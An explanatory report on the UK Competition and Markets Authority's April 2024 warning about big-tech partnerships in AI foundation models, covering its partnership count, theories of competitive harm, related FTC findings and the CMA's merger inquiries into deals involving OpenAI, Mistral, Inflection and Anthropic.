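# The UK competition authority's April 2024 warning about big-tech AI partnerships

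## What did the CMA publish in April 2024, and how did it count the partnerships?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection authority. It is a non-ministerial government department that reviews mergers, investigates markets and enforces competition and consumer law, among other work. It published a 24-page paper on the market for AI foundation models on 11 April 2024 and a longer technical report on 16 April. The CMA warned that a few large technology firms with market power in other digital markets could shape the foundation model market in their own interests. As part of its evidence, it had identified more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip supplier Nvidia.

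### Foundation models, compute and the value chain

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad body of data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), which opened the authority's review, lists chatbots, help with writing and code, and image generation as typical uses. Before training, the developer breaks the data into small pieces called tokens, which in text may be words or parts of words. The model then learns how likely the tokens are to occur together. This first stage, called pre-training, takes hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of data, much of it from public web pages. The developer can then fine-tune the model on a smaller collection, such as legal documents, to suit it to one kind of work.

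All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Conventional processors cannot handle the number of calculations, so developers run hundreds or thousands of specialised chips in parallel. According to the review's first full report, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), Meta used 2,048 Nvidia chips for 21 days to train its LLaMA model, and Microsoft and Nvidia used 4,480 for 90 days to train a larger one. A developer that needs compute on this scale can build a data centre, use a public supercomputer or rent from a cloud provider. In April 2024 most developers rented, and the largest cloud providers were Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

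The value chain is the series of steps from inputs (chips, data, skilled staff) through building a model to the products people use. Competition specialists call the input end "upstream" and the product end "downstream". A firm that owns several steps is vertically integrated. In other cases, one firm supplies compute, a second builds the model and a third puts it into a product.

Partnerships fall between these two arrangements because they link steps while the firms stay separate. In 2023 the CMA described long-term partnerships and strategic investments as an alternative to buying a company outright. Its leading example was Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

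### From the first review to "real concerns"

The CMA opened its review on 4 May 2023. That March, the government had asked regulators in a white paper to think about how they would support AI development. The CMA chose three themes: competition in the development of models, the effect of models on competition in other markets, and consumer protection. It left copyright, data protection, employment effects and the risks of artificial general intelligence to other bodies.

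The CMA published its first full report on 18 September 2023, after consulting more than 70 companies, academics and other interested parties. The report proposed seven principles for the market, which the CMA said it did not regard as "the finished article". Staff then discussed these with more than 30 interested parties, held a workshop with 45 people from universities and civil society, and had a last round of talks with about 20 parties in early 2024. The CMA describes this consultation in its technical report of 16 April, *AI Foundation Models* (2024).

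The CMA's shorter update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), had appeared five days earlier. The same day, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, presented the paper's main points to competition lawyers in Washington in her *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*.

The CMA sounded more concerned in April than it had the previous autumn. In the press release for its September report, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, chief executive Sarah Cardell spoke of AI's potential to "turbo charge productivity" and hoped that a collaborative approach would realise it. The April press release opened with another quotation from her: "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns."

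The CMA's concern had grown since September, when Cardell warned that a few players might come to dominate and said that the CMA was ready to intervene. By April, the CMA believed that the market was moving in that direction. It named three risks: that large firms would restrict access to inputs, that they would distort customers' choice of AI services, and that partnerships would extend those firms' existing power.

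Cardell also gave the competition authorities' own record as a reason. Over the previous 10 to 15 years, a small number of platforms had grown to dominate digital markets. With hindsight, Cardell thought the authorities could "almost certainly" have responded faster and seen sooner that their tools needed adapting. Technology markets can tip quickly towards one or two suppliers, and an authority that waits until the damage is plain may be unable to undo it.

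Cardell and the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, had already used this reasoning in the foreword to the May 2023 launch document, where they recalled how periods of invention in digital markets can end in concentrated market power. That history is a good reason to examine AI markets early, but it cannot establish that AI would follow the same course, and Cardell told the Washington audience that the outcome was uncertain.

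### Which firm was present at which level

The more direct evidence was a chart showing where the largest firms were active. The table below comes from the text description of the chart that the CMA published with the speech. Nvidia is not in the table because the chart covers only the other five firms.

| Level of the value chain | Firms present in April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Compute | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
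| Data | Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Model development | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Partnerships and agreements with developers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Model release (platforms that offer models to customers) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Search | Google, Microsoft |
| Social media | Meta |
| Mobile ecosystems | Apple, Google |
| PC operating systems and productivity software | Apple, Google, Microsoft |

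Google appears at eight of the nine levels, Microsoft at seven, Amazon at four, and Apple and Meta at three each. The upper half of the table matters most for the partnerships. It shows that Google, Microsoft and Amazon each supplied compute, had agreements with model developers and ran platforms on which developers offered their models. A young company that rented Google's computers might therefore also depend on Google to reach its customers, while competing with Google's own models.

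The CMA called the chart illustrative and non-exhaustive. A firm's name at a level means it was active there, whatever its market share. Apple and Google both appear under model development, for example, but the chart doesn't show which had the stronger model.

### Six principles, none of them binding

The April papers also contained the final version of the principles:

- Access: developers can get the data, compute and expertise they need, without undue restrictions.
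- Diversity: the market sustains a variety of models and business models, including open models, which other developers can adapt, as well as closed ones.
- Choice: businesses and consumers can decide how to use models, and can switch between them without becoming locked in to one provider.
- Fair dealing: firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct, such as forcing customers to take two products together or unfairly favouring their own services.
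- Transparency: businesses and consumers receive the right information about the risks and limits of models.
- Accountability: developers, and the businesses that deploy their models, answer for what the models produce.

The September list had a seventh principle, flexibility, which meant the freedom to switch between models or use several at once. The CMA merged it with choice because the two had the same underlying objective. It also expanded the fair dealing principle, adding that firms should not use vertical integration or partnerships to insulate themselves from competition.

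The principles are guidance, which the CMA wrote that it had designed to "help guide" the sector, and it urged firms to align their practices with them. A firm does not break the law just by ignoring one. Some of the conduct they describe can still be unlawful, since companies that supply AI already have duties under consumer law, but the CMA would have to act under the relevant statute. To compel a company to do anything, it had to use its legal powers, such as merger review and market investigations, or wait for the new powers in a digital markets bill then before Parliament.

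### What counted as a partnership

In the update paper, the CMA described "an interconnected web of over 90 partnerships" and included a map of some of them, noting that the list was incomplete. Most of the relevant definitions are in the notes to two larger maps in the technical report, and they affect how the number should be interpreted.

The CMA counted relationships between one of the six firms and a developer of foundation models, a business that uses such models in its services, or a supplier of data or of tools for developers. The partner could also be one of the six. The CMA gives the example of Microsoft's agreement to offer Meta's Llama 2 models. The total therefore covers more than large firms backing start-ups.

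The CMA searched public sources for relationships formed since 2019. It counted a partnership wherever either company publicly described the relationship as a "partnership" or "collaboration". This test is very broad, because companies use both words freely, including for ordinary sales agreements. It could also miss an important contract if the two firms called it a supply agreement or did not announce it.

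The CMA marked investments separately on its map and counted only cash. Cloud providers also fund developers with compute credits, which entitle the developer to use a set amount of the provider's computing capacity. The CMA acknowledged that an investment may combine cash and credits, and it cited press coverage of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. But a developer that received only credits would not appear on the map as having received an investment, even if it depended heavily on them.

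None of the mapped relationships involved one company buying all the shares of another. Most did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more, though the CMA cautioned that the details might vary. Some may have been announced but not yet completed. The CMA described the maps as a selection of key partnerships, so "over 90" is a minimum under a broad definition of partnership, and a stricter definition would have given a lower figure.

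The CMA's press release named Apple among the firms involved in the web of partnerships, but the CMA left Apple's own AI investments off its maps, according to the notes in the technical report. It understood that Apple had made several, some of them in neural networks and machine learning, but could not confirm that they concerned foundation models. A reader of the press release would reasonably have assumed that Apple's investments were part of the evidence.

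### Four types of partnership

The CMA found that the relationships it had mapped varied widely, and grouped them broadly by what one partner provided to the other.

In a compute partnership, a developer gains access to chips or supercomputers. The best-known example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft became the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's research and products, and built OpenAI's models into its own software.

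A data partnership gives one party access to the other's data, as in Google's agreement with the discussion site Reddit.

In a typical distribution partnership, one of the six firms adds a partner's model to the library on its own platform, as Amazon did with models from the developer Cohere. The CMA also included agreements to distribute software tools or computing infrastructure in this category, along with programmes that offer start-ups funding, compute and coaching.

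The last type is investment, where one of the six companies joins a funding round, often with venture capital firms and sometimes with another of the six. For example, Microsoft and Nvidia both joined a $1.3 billion round for the AI developer Inflection.

Many relationships belong to more than one type. Google supplied Anthropic with cloud services and took part in several of its funding rounds, including one of $300 million. The CMA discussed hiring separately from partnerships, although hiring can also tie two companies together. Microsoft had recruited Inflection's chief executive and other employees shortly before the April papers, and Cardell warned that hiring arrangements could have an effect similar to that of a full acquisition.

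### How much weight the number can bear

Every relationship in the total has the same weight. Amazon's listing of Cohere's models counts as much as Microsoft's multibillion-dollar arrangement with OpenAI, although the second gives far more scope for influence. The CMA also gave no baseline for the 90, such as how many developers had no tie to any of the six firms or how many partnerships these firms usually form in other young industries. It did cite a Stanford University tally of more than 330 known foundation models worldwide, but that is a count of models, and one developer may have released many.

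The CMA's maps show that several of the six firms often invested in or partnered with the same company, as Google and Nvidia did with the video start-up Runway. This overlap supports the CMA's point that the largest firms were extending their presence through other companies as well as through their own products.

It is harder to tell from the map how interconnection affects competition. The French developer Mistral, for example, had arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This could mean that three large firms were gaining a hold on a promising rival, or that a small company had avoided depending on any one of them.

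The CMA accepted much of this. It wrote in the update paper that such partnerships are a normal part of investment in technology, that they may be essential to the success of independent developers, and that it would have to judge each on its own facts. A count of partnerships cannot show that a large firm controls its partner, because control depends on voting rights, board seats, exclusivity clauses and how hard it is in practice to switch suppliers. A count is even less able to show harm, which depends on how the firms use any influence they have.

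Public announcements rarely include these terms. Cardell called some of the arrangements "complex and opaque" and said the CMA might not have enough information to assess them without using its merger powers. This was one of her reasons for stepping up merger review.

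## How could these partnerships harm competition?

The CMA's main fear was foreclosure, in which a firm weakens a rival by denying it an input, such as compute, or access to customers, or by supplying either on worse terms. In competition authorities' terms, a firm has the ability to foreclose a rival only if the rival has no good alternative, and the incentive only if it gains more than it gives up. The CMA argued that the largest technology firms could have both.

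The big tech firms were able to harm competition because they had a hold on compute and data at one end of the value chain and, at the other, on the search engines, phones and office software through which people would come to use AI. They also had an incentive to do so, because AI threatened their existing businesses. If people start putting their questions to a chatbot, for example, they may use a search engine less, which gives the search company a strong reason to make sure that the chatbot is its own. A firm in that position could use its power to defend its old markets and move into new ones.

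### Restricting access to inputs

A cloud provider that also develops its own model could refuse to rent chips to a competing developer, charge that developer more, or make it wait. The developer would then train a weaker model, or train it later. The CMA said this might benefit the provider by shielding its own model, or a partner's, from competition. It might also protect the provider's related products, because a capable model could be the basis for a new kind of search engine or office software.

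The CMA's evidence on compute in April 2024 was mostly about scarcity, with developers facing long waits for the most advanced chips. But the CMA also recorded signs that the shortage might ease. Intel, AMD and the large cloud providers had released or announced chips to compete with Nvidia's, and some developers were building smaller models. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) gives the example of Microsoft's Phi-2, which had 2.7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Microsoft claimed Phi-2 beat a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on some tests of coding and reasoning. Control of compute matters less if small models can compete, although the most advanced models were still getting larger.

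Control of data can harm competition in a similar way. Some people the CMA consulted feared that large firms would use their bargaining power or exclusive contracts to license data that smaller developers could not then obtain.

The remaining input is expertise. The CMA cited press reports that OpenAI had offered Google's researchers up to $10 million a year and that Google had responded with stock worth millions. High pay benefits researchers and is not anti-competitive in itself, but Cardell worried about a more extreme outcome, in which challengers could no longer hire and keep any of the few people able to build these models.

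### Steering customers

A firm that controls a widely used product can steer that product's users to its own model or a partner's. It might preinstall the model, bundle it with other software, or make it work better with the product than rival models do. By April 2024, Microsoft had built its own models and OpenAI's into Office, Windows and the Bing search engine, and Google was using its own model in search. Someone whose word processor already includes an assistant has less reason to look for another, even a better one. The firm earns money from the assistant and also keeps the customer from switching to a competitor's software.

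The CMA accepted that this kind of integration can benefit customers. For example, an assistant that can read the document on the screen is more useful than one in a separate window. To tell an improvement from an exclusionary tactic, an authority would need to know whether rival assistants could get the same technical access and how easily users could change the default.

Exclusive or favourable access to a leading model could also strengthen the firm that deploys it, because its competitors would have to build their products on weaker models. If the firm won users as a result, it might collect more data from them, and could use that data to improve the model further.

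### Extending power through partnerships

A large firm that offers a developer both compute and customers can ask for exclusivity, a share of revenue and early access to new models in return. The CMA recognised that incumbents might use such deals to "quash competitive threats", even where it was uncertain that the threats would materialise. For instance, a developer that might have built a new search engine could end up supplying its model to an existing one.

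Partnerships also make it more profitable to restrict inputs and steer customers. A cloud provider with a stake in one developer gains when that developer's competitors struggle. A software company that shares in a partner's revenue gains when it promotes the partner's model. This is why the CMA called its three risks interlinked. In a diagram that accompanied Cardell's speech, control of inputs and routes to market encourages partnerships and lets firms restrict access and choice, which protects or extends their power. The diagram loops back to the start because greater market power could tighten a firm's control of inputs and customers.

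### An invented example of foreclosure

The figures in this example are fictional, not the CMA's. A cloud firm earns £20 million a year in profit from selling compute to a rival AI company with 100,000 customers. If the cloud firm cuts the rival off, it will earn £800 a year on each customer who switches to its own AI product.

| Share of the rival's customers who switch to the cloud firm | Profit gained | Profit lost on compute | Net result |
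|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £16 million | £20 million | £4 million loss |
| 25% | £20 million | £20 million | Break even |
| 40% | £32 million | £20 million | £12 million gain |

The figures in the table apply only if the rival cannot replace the compute. If it can rent similar chips elsewhere at a similar price, it will keep its customers, and the cloud firm will have given up £20 million for nothing.

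A chip shortage makes foreclosure cheaper. Suppose the cloud firm can resell the rival's capacity to other customers for a profit of £15 million. Cutting the rival off then costs only £5 million, which the cloud firm recovers if 6.25% of the rival's customers switch.

A partnership can also change whether the move is profitable. Suppose that 20% of the customers switch to the cloud firm's own product and another 20% switch to a partner, which also earns £800 on each of them. If the cloud firm is entitled to 30% of the partner's profit, it receives £4.8 million from those customers on top of its own £16 million. The total gain of £20.8 million turns what would have been a loss into a profit. A stake in the rival itself would have the opposite effect, since the cloud firm would share the rival's losses.

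To make a finding, the CMA would have had to estimate the profit on compute sold to competing developers, the price and availability of alternatives, the share of customers who would move to the cloud firm or its partner, and the value of each of those customers. It would also have had to show that customers would be worse off, through higher prices or poorer products. The update paper contains no such estimates and cites no case of a cloud provider cutting off a rival developer. A regulator does not need that much evidence to issue a warning or open an inquiry, but the paper established only that foreclosure was plausible, not that it was likely.

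### When a market tips to one provider

The damage would be greater in a market that tips, meaning that an early lead feeds on itself until one or a few providers hold most of the market. The CMA named three features that make this more likely:

- High returns to scale in data: more data keeps making the product better, so the provider with the most users can improve fastest.
- Personalisation: an assistant that has learned a user's habits is hard to give up, because a new one has to start from nothing.
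- Network effects: a product becomes more valuable to each user as other people join, as a messaging service does.

In such a market, a newcomer with better technology may still fail. The CMA thought some areas where firms were deploying models already had these features, but it did not claim that every AI market would.

In early 2024, the market for developing AI models did not appear to have tipped. Developers had released more than 120 models in about six months, and both Google and Anthropic claimed to have matched or beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on some tests. But tipping depends on which models people use, and the number of models available does not measure that.

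### The partnerships that worried the CMA most

The CMA listed four factors that would raise its concern about a particular deal:

- Either partner already has power over an input that is critical to developing models.
- Some or all of the models involved are highly capable and have significant potential.
- Either partner already has power in a market where firms use the models, or could use them.
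- Either partner gains influence over how the other develops or deploys models, particularly where the two exchange information and their incentives may align.

An exclusive compute contract with a leading developer, combined with a large stake in the developer and access to its research, could meet every factor on the CMA's list, unlike a simple catalogue listing. But the CMA did not set thresholds or say how many factors a deal had to meet. It described the factors as indicative and expected to revise them as it reviewed more cases.

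### The case for partnerships

The CMA conceded that independent developers may need partnerships. The main reason is that a developer has to pay for an expensive training run before it has a product to sell. A large technology company can offer it money, chips and a route to customers in a single deal, which the CMA thought could help developers obtain scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster and more widely.

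Money from large firms had helped to pay for competition between models. Amazon and Google had both backed Anthropic, whose Claude 3 model competed with GPT-4, from Microsoft's partner OpenAI.

Whether a deal helps or harms competition therefore depends on what would have happened without it. If the developer would have found the money and compute elsewhere, the deal may only have made it less independent. If the developer would have closed or never trained a competitive model, customers would have had one fewer option without the deal. The effect may also depend on whether the large firm would otherwise have built a rival model.

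### What the contracts contained

The CMA had worked from public announcements, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, obtained agreements and internal documents for three of the largest deals. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide them. Its staff described the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The table shows the sums the staff took from public reports.

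| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment linked to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff called this arrangement circular spending because a large part of the investment comes back to the cloud provider as revenue. The arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One provider noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. The developer's commitment also makes it costly for the developer to switch providers.

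The contracts gave the cloud providers a share in the developers' success and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted and to receive exclusive or equal treatment. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for itself. Such terms protect the partner's cloud customers from getting an inferior product, but they also remove one of the developer's best ways to win customers directly.

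The cloud providers also received confidential information, including financial results and details of how the models worked, while all three were developing models of their own. At least one had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. The documents also show that at least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" to becoming a significant model developer itself, which could eventually add a competitor to the market. But executives at one company agreed that it made little sense to spend money on both a partner and their own models, an attitude that could remove a competitor.

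One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing capacity. Of the FTC staff's findings, this comes closest to the CMA's fear about restricted inputs. But the document describes a shortage and does not show that the provider held chips back to protect its partner. The staff did not know whether the shortage had eased since.

Technical barriers also made switching providers harder. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership. Amazon's software for its own AI chips works only with those chips, so a developer that relies on them would have to rewrite code to move to another provider.

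In return, the developers received technical support, access to business customers and discounts on compute. Some of the discounts were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, although the staff could not compare them with what other large customers had negotiated privately.

These findings illustrate the CMA's fourth factor, influence and the exchange of information, but they do not measure harm. The FTC staff wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies in the market. The three deals were also chosen for their size, so their terms may differ from those of most partnerships on the CMA's map.

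### Too early or too weak?

Two FTC commissioners thought its staff had gone too far. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts about the contracts but objected to the chapter on their possible effects. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and that the FTC should not have published speculation about the future. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns but thought the report left "no doubt" that the three cloud providers played significant roles in shaping AI markets.

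They were criticising the FTC's report, but the same objection applies to the CMA's paper, which was also largely a forecast and rested on less evidence about contracts. The objection is more to the timing than to the theory. Ferguson himself wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to big technology firms' dominance, and that the FTC should stop those firms from blunting that challenge by controlling AI innovators. The CMA's argument about incentives starts from the same premise.

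A competition authority can reasonably worry about a supplier that competes with its customer and can also see that customer's finances and research, even though the FTC staff accused nobody of breaking the law. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* found nothing disturbing in the staff's report.

Other critics wanted the CMA to be tougher. Cowen, Yakhno and Russell, in *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, found its September 2023 report too indecisive about the risk of monopoly. The CMA's stronger language in April 2024 partly met that criticism. Campaign groups then pressed it to act. In a May 2024 submission, Article 19 (2024) and other organisations argued that authorities could have prevented Google's dominance in search by stopping acquisitions and anti-competitive deals early, and that unwinding it now would be difficult and expensive. Foxglove and several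 other groups urged the CMA to investigate, and potentially undo, Microsoft's deals with Inflection and Mistral and Amazon's with Anthropic.

Much of this disagreement is about which mistake would do more harm. Blocking a harmless partnership may deprive a developer of the money and compute it needs to compete, but if an authority waits too long, the developer may no longer be able to manage without its partner. The case for acting early is strongest where a market is likely to tip towards one dominant firm.

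## Did the partnerships count as mergers under UK law?

The CMA examined five AI deals between December 2023 and March 2025 and decided that only Microsoft's hiring of nearly all of Inflection's staff was a merger it could review. It cleared that deal. In the other four cases, it had no power under merger law to examine whether the deal harmed competition, which was the question its April 2024 paper had raised.

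### The legal test

The CMA reviews mergers under the Enterprise Act 2002. Before it can judge a deal's effect on competition, it has to find a "relevant merger situation". At the time of the 2024 decisions, a completed deal had to meet three conditions:

- Control: two enterprises have "ceased to be distinct", meaning that they have come under common ownership or control.
- Size: the target's UK turnover is above £70 million, or the two businesses together account for at least 25% of the supply or purchase of some kind of goods or services in the UK, and the deal adds to that share.
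- Time: no more than four months have passed since the deal took place or, if later, since the important facts about it became known.

An investor can have control in this sense without owning a majority of the shares. The lowest of the three levels of control is material influence over a company's policy, for instance through the power to veto proposals. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. At the next level, de facto control, an investor can determine the policy even without a majority. The highest level, legal control, is a controlling interest. Moving up a level counts as a new merger, according to *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes. An investor that already has material influence can therefore come under review again if it gains de facto control.

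If a deal meets all the conditions, the CMA asks whether it has substantially lessened competition in the UK, or may be expected to. In the first phase of an inquiry, a realistic prospect of this is enough to justify a longer second phase. None of the five deals reached the second phase.

| Deal | Comments invited | Formal launch | Decision | Ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 8 Dec 2023 | 4 Mar 2025 | 5 Mar 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Did not qualify |
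| Microsoft–Mistral | 24 Apr 2024 | 16 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | No material influence | Did not qualify |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 24 Apr 2024 | 16 Jul 2024 | 4 Sep 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of substantially less competition | Cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 24 Apr 2024 | 8 Aug 2024 | 27 Sep 2024 | Too small in the UK on both turnover and share of supply | Did not qualify |
| Alphabet (Google)–Anthropic | 30 Jul 2024 | 24 Oct 2024 | 19 Nov 2024 | No material influence | Did not qualify |

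The CMA gives most of these dates on its case pages: *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) and *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). The launch date for Amazon's deal comes from PYMNTS's *UK's CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won't Lessen Competition in AI*.

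The OpenAI inquiry was already four months old when the CMA published its April 2024 paper, so the paper foreshadowed only the other four inquiries. Thirteen days after publishing it, the CMA invited comments on three of them. The formal launch dates are a poor guide to how long each inquiry took, and two inquiries formally lasted one day. A launch starts a 40-working-day limit for the first phase, and the CMA did much of its work beforehand.

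### Mistral and Anthropic

The Mistral case was the simplest. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and it had no board seat or special voting rights.

The CMA also considered whether Microsoft might have gained influence over Mistral through its contracts. It said a compute or distribution agreement could confer material influence if it made the developer dependent on the supplier. Exclusivity, or limits on how the developer sold its technology, would suggest such influence. The law firm Weil described this reasoning as the CMA's framework for judging AI partnerships. Mistral's agreements did not make it dependent on Microsoft, because Mistral bought most of its compute elsewhere and also offered its models through Amazon and the data company Snowflake.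 Mistral's ties to several large firms had looked ambiguous on the CMA's map of partnerships, but in this inquiry the range of suppliers was evidence of its independence.

Amazon had a much bigger stake in Anthropic. It had invested $4 billion in notes convertible into non-voting shares and had become Anthropic's main cloud provider. It also had a right to be consulted on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon was also entitled to early notice of any potential change of control over Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer.

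The CMA thought that rights of this kind could contribute to material influence, but it never decided whether they did. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that the partnership met neither size test for review. Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, and the CMA found no category of goods or services in which the two companies together had a 25% share. A multibillion-dollar investment in a leading developer therefore fell outside merger review because the developer's UK business was small. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership would lessen competition, although PYMNTS reported in its headline that it would not.

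Google's investment in Anthropic did not count as a merger because it did not give Google enough control. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google held only non-voting shares and could not appoint a director. Google had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar ones, and Anthropic got its compute, distribution and funding from several companies. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the two firms, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

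This inquiry also supports Cardell's complaint that the partnerships were opaque. Google had set out some of its rights in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of those rights only on 18 April 2024, a week after its update paper, while looking into Amazon's deal.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the hardest to classify. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, including $1 billion in July 2019 and $10 billion in January 2023. It was OpenAI's largest investor, but it could not appoint a director, and its votes generally covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled day-to-day management.

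Microsoft's contracts gave it more leverage than its votes did. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions, such as artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could still sell its own models, subject to restrictions, and the two companies shared revenue.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their terms on computing capacity in January 2025, while the inquiry was under way. Microsoft remained the exclusive host for OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses build on its models, but now had only a right of first refusal on other new capacity. It allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This enabled OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a joint venture that planned an initial $100 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in the United States.

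The CMA had opened the inquiry because of events at OpenAI over five days in November 2023. On 17 November, the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later, Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft promised a job to any of them who wanted one. On the evening of 21 November, OpenAI's management announced that Altman would return and most of the board would change. If Microsoft had in effect decided who ran OpenAI, that would have been strong evidence of de facto control.

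The CMA needed to find de facto control because it could no longer review the influence Microsoft already had. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, and the CMA agreed. The CMA had not thought the deal worth investigating in 2019, when the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on the new agreements, and the CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. By December 2023, it was years too late to review the 2019 deal.

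Microsoft's admission did it little harm in this inquiry because the CMA could not review influence dating from 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its leverage.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft. He might not have returned without the company's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition for his return. Microsoft influenced the choice of the new board only indirectly, through Altman, and its role was not decisive.

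The CMA found stronger evidence of influence in the companies' ordinary dealings. Microsoft's control over compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with businesses that used other clouds. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA withheld much of this evidence as commercially confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check its judgement.

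There was also evidence that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. In October 2024, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and it obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks. It had also made a deal with Apple and launched a version of ChatGPT for large businesses. Microsoft told the CMA that this version directly targeted Microsoft's own customers.

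The CMA decided that Microsoft exerted "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, but that Microsoft could not determine that policy. It acknowledged that no "bright line" separates influencing policy from determining it. The CMA assessed control as it stood in March 2025 and gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's compute. It did not say whether it would have reached a different answer a year earlier, when Microsoft was still the exclusive supplier.

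The case ended there, so the CMA never tested its theory of harm. It had feared that Microsoft might restrict rival cloud providers' and software companies' access to OpenAI's models, which were then widely regarded as the best available. It was also concerned about competition among suppliers of AI compute, for whom OpenAI could be an important customer.

### Why hiring Inflection's staff counted

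In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, without buying the company. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and Pi's users.

Hiring staff is not normally a merger, but the Enterprise Act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". A company can therefore acquire an enterprise without acquiring the legal entity behind it. In a 2015 case, the UK Supreme Court distinguished taking over a working combination of assets from acquiring "bare assets", such as equipment or employees that a buyer could have found separately on the open market.

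Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that each employee had chosen individually to move, that no job offer depended on anyone else accepting, and that the recruits now worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA considered what the former Inflection employees could do together. It reasoned that AI products quickly become obsolete without people who can keep developing them, so the development team is the core of the business. Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how, established projects and a plan for consumer products. The team could continue this work immediately, while Inflection needed some of its former employees to help their replacements under a transition agreement. Microsoft had made the job offers only after securing the promise not to sue, which suggests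 a single planned transaction more than a series of separate hires. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise, and the licence reinforced that conclusion.

The deal also had to pass the size test. Inflection's turnover was too low, so the CMA used the companies' share of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had between 60% and 70%, with Inflection contributing no more than five percentage points. Counting ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's helped the deal qualify. The CMA did this because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, although the CMA could no longer review that influence as a merger.

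The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, was broadly as capable as many others and stood out for its emotional intelligence, but it had few users and had struggled to keep them. Competitors did not regard Pi as a serious threat and could have copied its features if consumers came to value them. Inflection's service for businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA heard from saw anything that made it more attractive than established competitors' services.

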